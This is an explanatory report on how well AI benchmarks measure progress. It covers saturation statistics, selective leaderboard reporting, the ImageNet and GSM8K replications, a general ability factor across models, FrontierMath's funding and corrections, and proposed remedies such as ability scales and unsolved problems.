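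The result for reasoning and knowledge is harder to interpret. Taller people tend to have longer arms, but a tape measure can still measure height and arm length correctly. Similarly, models with better reasoning may usually have more knowledge, because better training improves both. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate out a model's general ability. Their result therefore shows that the labels add little to comparisons of today's models, but not that the tests measure the wrong things.

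### Ties at the top

Even a valid benchmark can become saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how often this happens. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap's standard error, the typical size of a chance difference:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error

saturation index = exp(−R²)

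The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high if the index is at least 0.7, as it was for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

That count depends heavily on how one calculates the error. Some benchmarks had a few dozen questions and others had hundreds of thousands. To keep the largest from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. Suppose that the best model scores 90 per cent and the fifth-best scores 88 on a test of 1,000 questions:

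| Questions counted | Standard error | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (their rule) | 7.9 points | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| All 1,000 | 1.4 points | 1.43 | 0.13 |

The same two scores count as very high saturation in the first row and low saturation in the second. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the second method on their own data, only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed, so the study is a better guide to their relative saturation than to how many are saturated.

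The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. A benchmark on which five models all scored 10 per cent would count as highly saturated, although none of them had solved the task. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and admit that it is hard to distinguish from saturation in practice.

The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 42.9 per cent of those released in the past two years to 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. In an analysis of all the factors together, however, both age and small size predicted saturation fairly consistently. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, because a larger test has a smaller error.

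### Why the same tests persist

Despite these problems, researchers tend to keep using the same tests. In 2021 Bernard Koch and colleagues traced which datasets AI papers had used from 2015 to 2020. In most areas, researchers concentrated on fewer datasets over time. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses across the field.

Some concentration on shared benchmarks is useful because it makes methods comparable, but it also serves researchers' careers. An author who reports a higher score on a familiar benchmark can show progress in one line, while an author with a new test must first persuade reviewers that the test is good. Branford and Kraft point out that the winners receive citations, downloads and public trust, and that these rewards go increasingly to laboratories with industry money, since few others can afford to build a competitive system. They stress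 that the harm doesn't require bad intentions, because each choice is defensible on its own.

Companies can also choose which results to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

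Publishing only the best of many results raises a score even if nobody has trained for the test. Suppose Meta's 27 versions were all equally good and chance typically moved each rating by 10 points. The highest rating would then be about 20 points too high on average. The versions surely differed in quality, so some of Meta's gain from choosing among them would have been real.

Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

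### ImageNet, rebuilt

If years of competition had mainly taught researchers the quirks of a particular test, the newest systems should lose the most when they face fresh questions. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, put this to the test. They followed the original recipe as closely as they could. They took photographs of the same kinds of objects from the same website, Flickr, from about the same years, and hired workers on the same online marketplace to check the labels. The result was a new set of 10,000 images, which they gave to models from a decade of research. These are some of them, weakest first:

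| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |

Scores fell by 11 to 14 points, which is far too much to be chance. But the ranking barely changed, and the better models lost slightly less than the others. A straight line fits the results well:

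new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

According to this line, a model that improved from 70 to 80 per cent on the old images would improve from 57.5 to 68.6 per cent on the new ones, a slightly larger gain. Recht and colleagues concluded that overfitting, here meaning adaptation to the particular test images, was unlikely to have caused the drop.

They thought the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest photographs they had collected, the models got almost exactly their original scores. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the team had matched the difficulty of the old and new images, which left less than 4 points unexplained.

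Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt went further in 2024 with ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different from it. When they trained the main model designs from ImageNet's history from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. This is strong evidence that competition on a single test had found methods that were better in general, even though Raji and colleagues were right that ImageNet was a haphazard collection.

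Language models, unlike image classifiers, are trained on text from the internet, which may include the test questions. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote a new version of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on it, which suggests that they had partly memorised the original, but the leading models' scores fell very little.

But Hardt has also found evidence that rising benchmark scores can exaggerate progress. He, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner gave older and newer language models the same extra practice on the kinds of question used in two popular benchmarks. Most of the newer models' advantage disappeared, apparently because their developers had included more such practice in the original training. These findings are compatible with the ImageNet results, because a benchmark can identify better methods when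 all the models have been prepared in the same way but can mislead when some have been prepared more.

### One factor behind many scores

Another way to look for general ability is to check whether models that do well on one test also do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on quite different ones, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain this. Statisticians can measure how strong the pattern is by finding the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variation between individuals. For people, it typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent.

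*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed the scores of 19 language models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. One factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. The paper cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which found 66 per cent across 591 models.

A factor this strong is hard to explain if scores reflect only skill at each test. In the invented example at the beginning of this report, a score was the sum of ability and test-specific skill. If two tests measure the same ability and their specific skills are independent, the correlation between the tests equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from ability. The correlation would be 0.90 before people train for the tests, 0.36 afterwards, and zero if the scores contained no shared ability. In Krakauer's data, the average correlation was 0.71 even after he removed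 the tendency of later models to do better on everything.

Practice may still explain part of what the tests share. A developer who trains a model for one famous benchmark usually trains it for the others too, and a company with more money can do more of this. Krakauer also notes that all the models learned from much the same text. Ilić and Gignac prefer the term "general achievement" to "intelligence" because they found little sign that the models could handle new kinds of problems.

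Krakauer thinks the factor is weakening as models specialise. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent after September 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived. He acknowledges that the second figure comes from just four models. In a cumulative analysis of old and new models together, the factor still explained 93 per cent of the variation at the end.

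Krakauer also reports that most of the correlations between benchmarks turn negative once he removes the general factor, which he interprets as specialisation that the factor had hidden. Much of this effect is probably arithmetic. The factor is close to an average of the five scores, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, this alone makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The specialisation may be real, but it will take more models to show it.

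Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models in much the same way. This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure reasoning separately, but it is to be expected if, as the general factor suggests, models differ mainly in overall capability.

### FrontierMath

New tests are a further check, because developers have had little time to adapt to them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, commissioned mathematicians to write unpublished problems for its benchmark FrontierMath. Its hardest group, Tier 4, has research-level problems that could take a specialist weeks. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

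The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. The change of version can't explain the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5 per cent would have solved less than 9 per cent of the others. If all seven removed problems counted as failures, Astra would still score about 84 per cent.

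FrontierMath's funding gives more reason to worry. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI paid for the benchmark, that neither OpenAI nor Epoch disclosed this until OpenAI announced o3, and that OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. They say the arrangement undermines the conditions for trustworthy evaluation. That criticism is fair, but there is some evidence against the suspicion that the scores were false. Epoch had withheld 20 of the Tier 4 problems from OpenAI, and in January 2026 it reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 10 of those 20 but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see.

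It is therefore hard to believe that models gained more than 90 points just by learning the test. The problems cover many branches of mathematics, and most require a long calculation that cannot be looked up. The models may instead have learned a particular kind of mathematics, in which each problem has a single answer that a computer can check. A solver can sometimes find such an answer by spotting a numerical pattern, but a mathematician would also have to prove it. Mathematicians also usually choose their own questions. Developers have good reason to train on problems with such answers, because they can check them automatically.

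### Hidden and renewed tests

The most common remedy is to keep the questions private. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that this delays saturation, and they advise benchmark builders not to rely on it. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show much either way. Keeping the questions private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still produce millions of similar questions, as ARC Prize believes they did with its puzzles.

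Builders can also replace the questions regularly, but it is difficult to make the new questions exactly as hard as the old ones. In the ImageNet replication, a careful team using the original instructions still produced a test on which models scored more than 10 points lower. Anyone who renews a benchmark therefore also has to run the older models on the new version, or a change in the questions will look like a change in the models.

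Some of the advice from Bean and colleagues takes much less work to follow, such as defining the ability being tested, stating what the test leaves out and reporting the uncertainty in each score. Larger tests also help to separate models with similar scores, although they cost more to run.

### Scales of ability

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose rating the questions before scoring the models. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences or understanding other people's beliefs. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of a panel of five people.

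A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, provided that the questions demand no more than that level of anything else. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62 per cent of the relevant questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions to the test would lower the model's average below 40 per cent but leave its ability at 4.3.

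The ratings also show that one set of civil service exam questions, presented as a test of logical reasoning, requires a good deal of several other abilities. Some benchmarks of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty, so they could not distinguish a fairly good model from a very good one.

Zhou and colleagues then used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 models would get right. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, their method gave the first a higher chance of success about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This fell to 81 per cent for kinds of task new to the method and to 75 per cent for entirely new benchmarks. A rival method, based on a language model trained on the text of the questions, did just as well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

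Prediction is a good test of the scales, because someone who buys an AI system mostly wants to know whether it will succeed at a new task. An average benchmark score doesn't help predict success on a particular question. But the scales cover only text, and the strongest of the 15 models had already passed level 5 on some of them, where few questions were left to test it. All 15 models are also much weaker than today's. Developers could still train a model on questions that resemble those with high ratings, but they would have to do so for many abilities at once.

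### Problems that nobody has solved

The last remedy is to use targets that people want to reach for their own sake. Epoch has begun adding unsolved problems to FrontierMath, including a set named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left more than a thousand questions for others to work on. A model can't have memorised the solution to an unsolved problem, and a correct solution is useful however the model found it.

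It can be hard to tell whether a problem is unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them, which was helpful but not new mathematics.

The number of Erdős problems solved could also become a target. The problems vary widely in difficulty and importance, and some have stayed open mainly because few people have tried them. A company that wants a high count will start with the neglected ones. The count would then be weak evidence of whether its model could solve a famous problem, although mathematicians would still have the solutions.

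Open problems are also poor at measuring partial progress. A model that comes close to a proof scores the same as one that gets nowhere, just as almost every system in 2005 would have scored the same on Nilsson's employment test. Mathematics is also unusual in that checking a solution can be far easier than finding one. It would be much harder to draw up a similar list of open problems for nursing or city planning, where it may take years to see whether a solution works, and people may disagree about whether it has.
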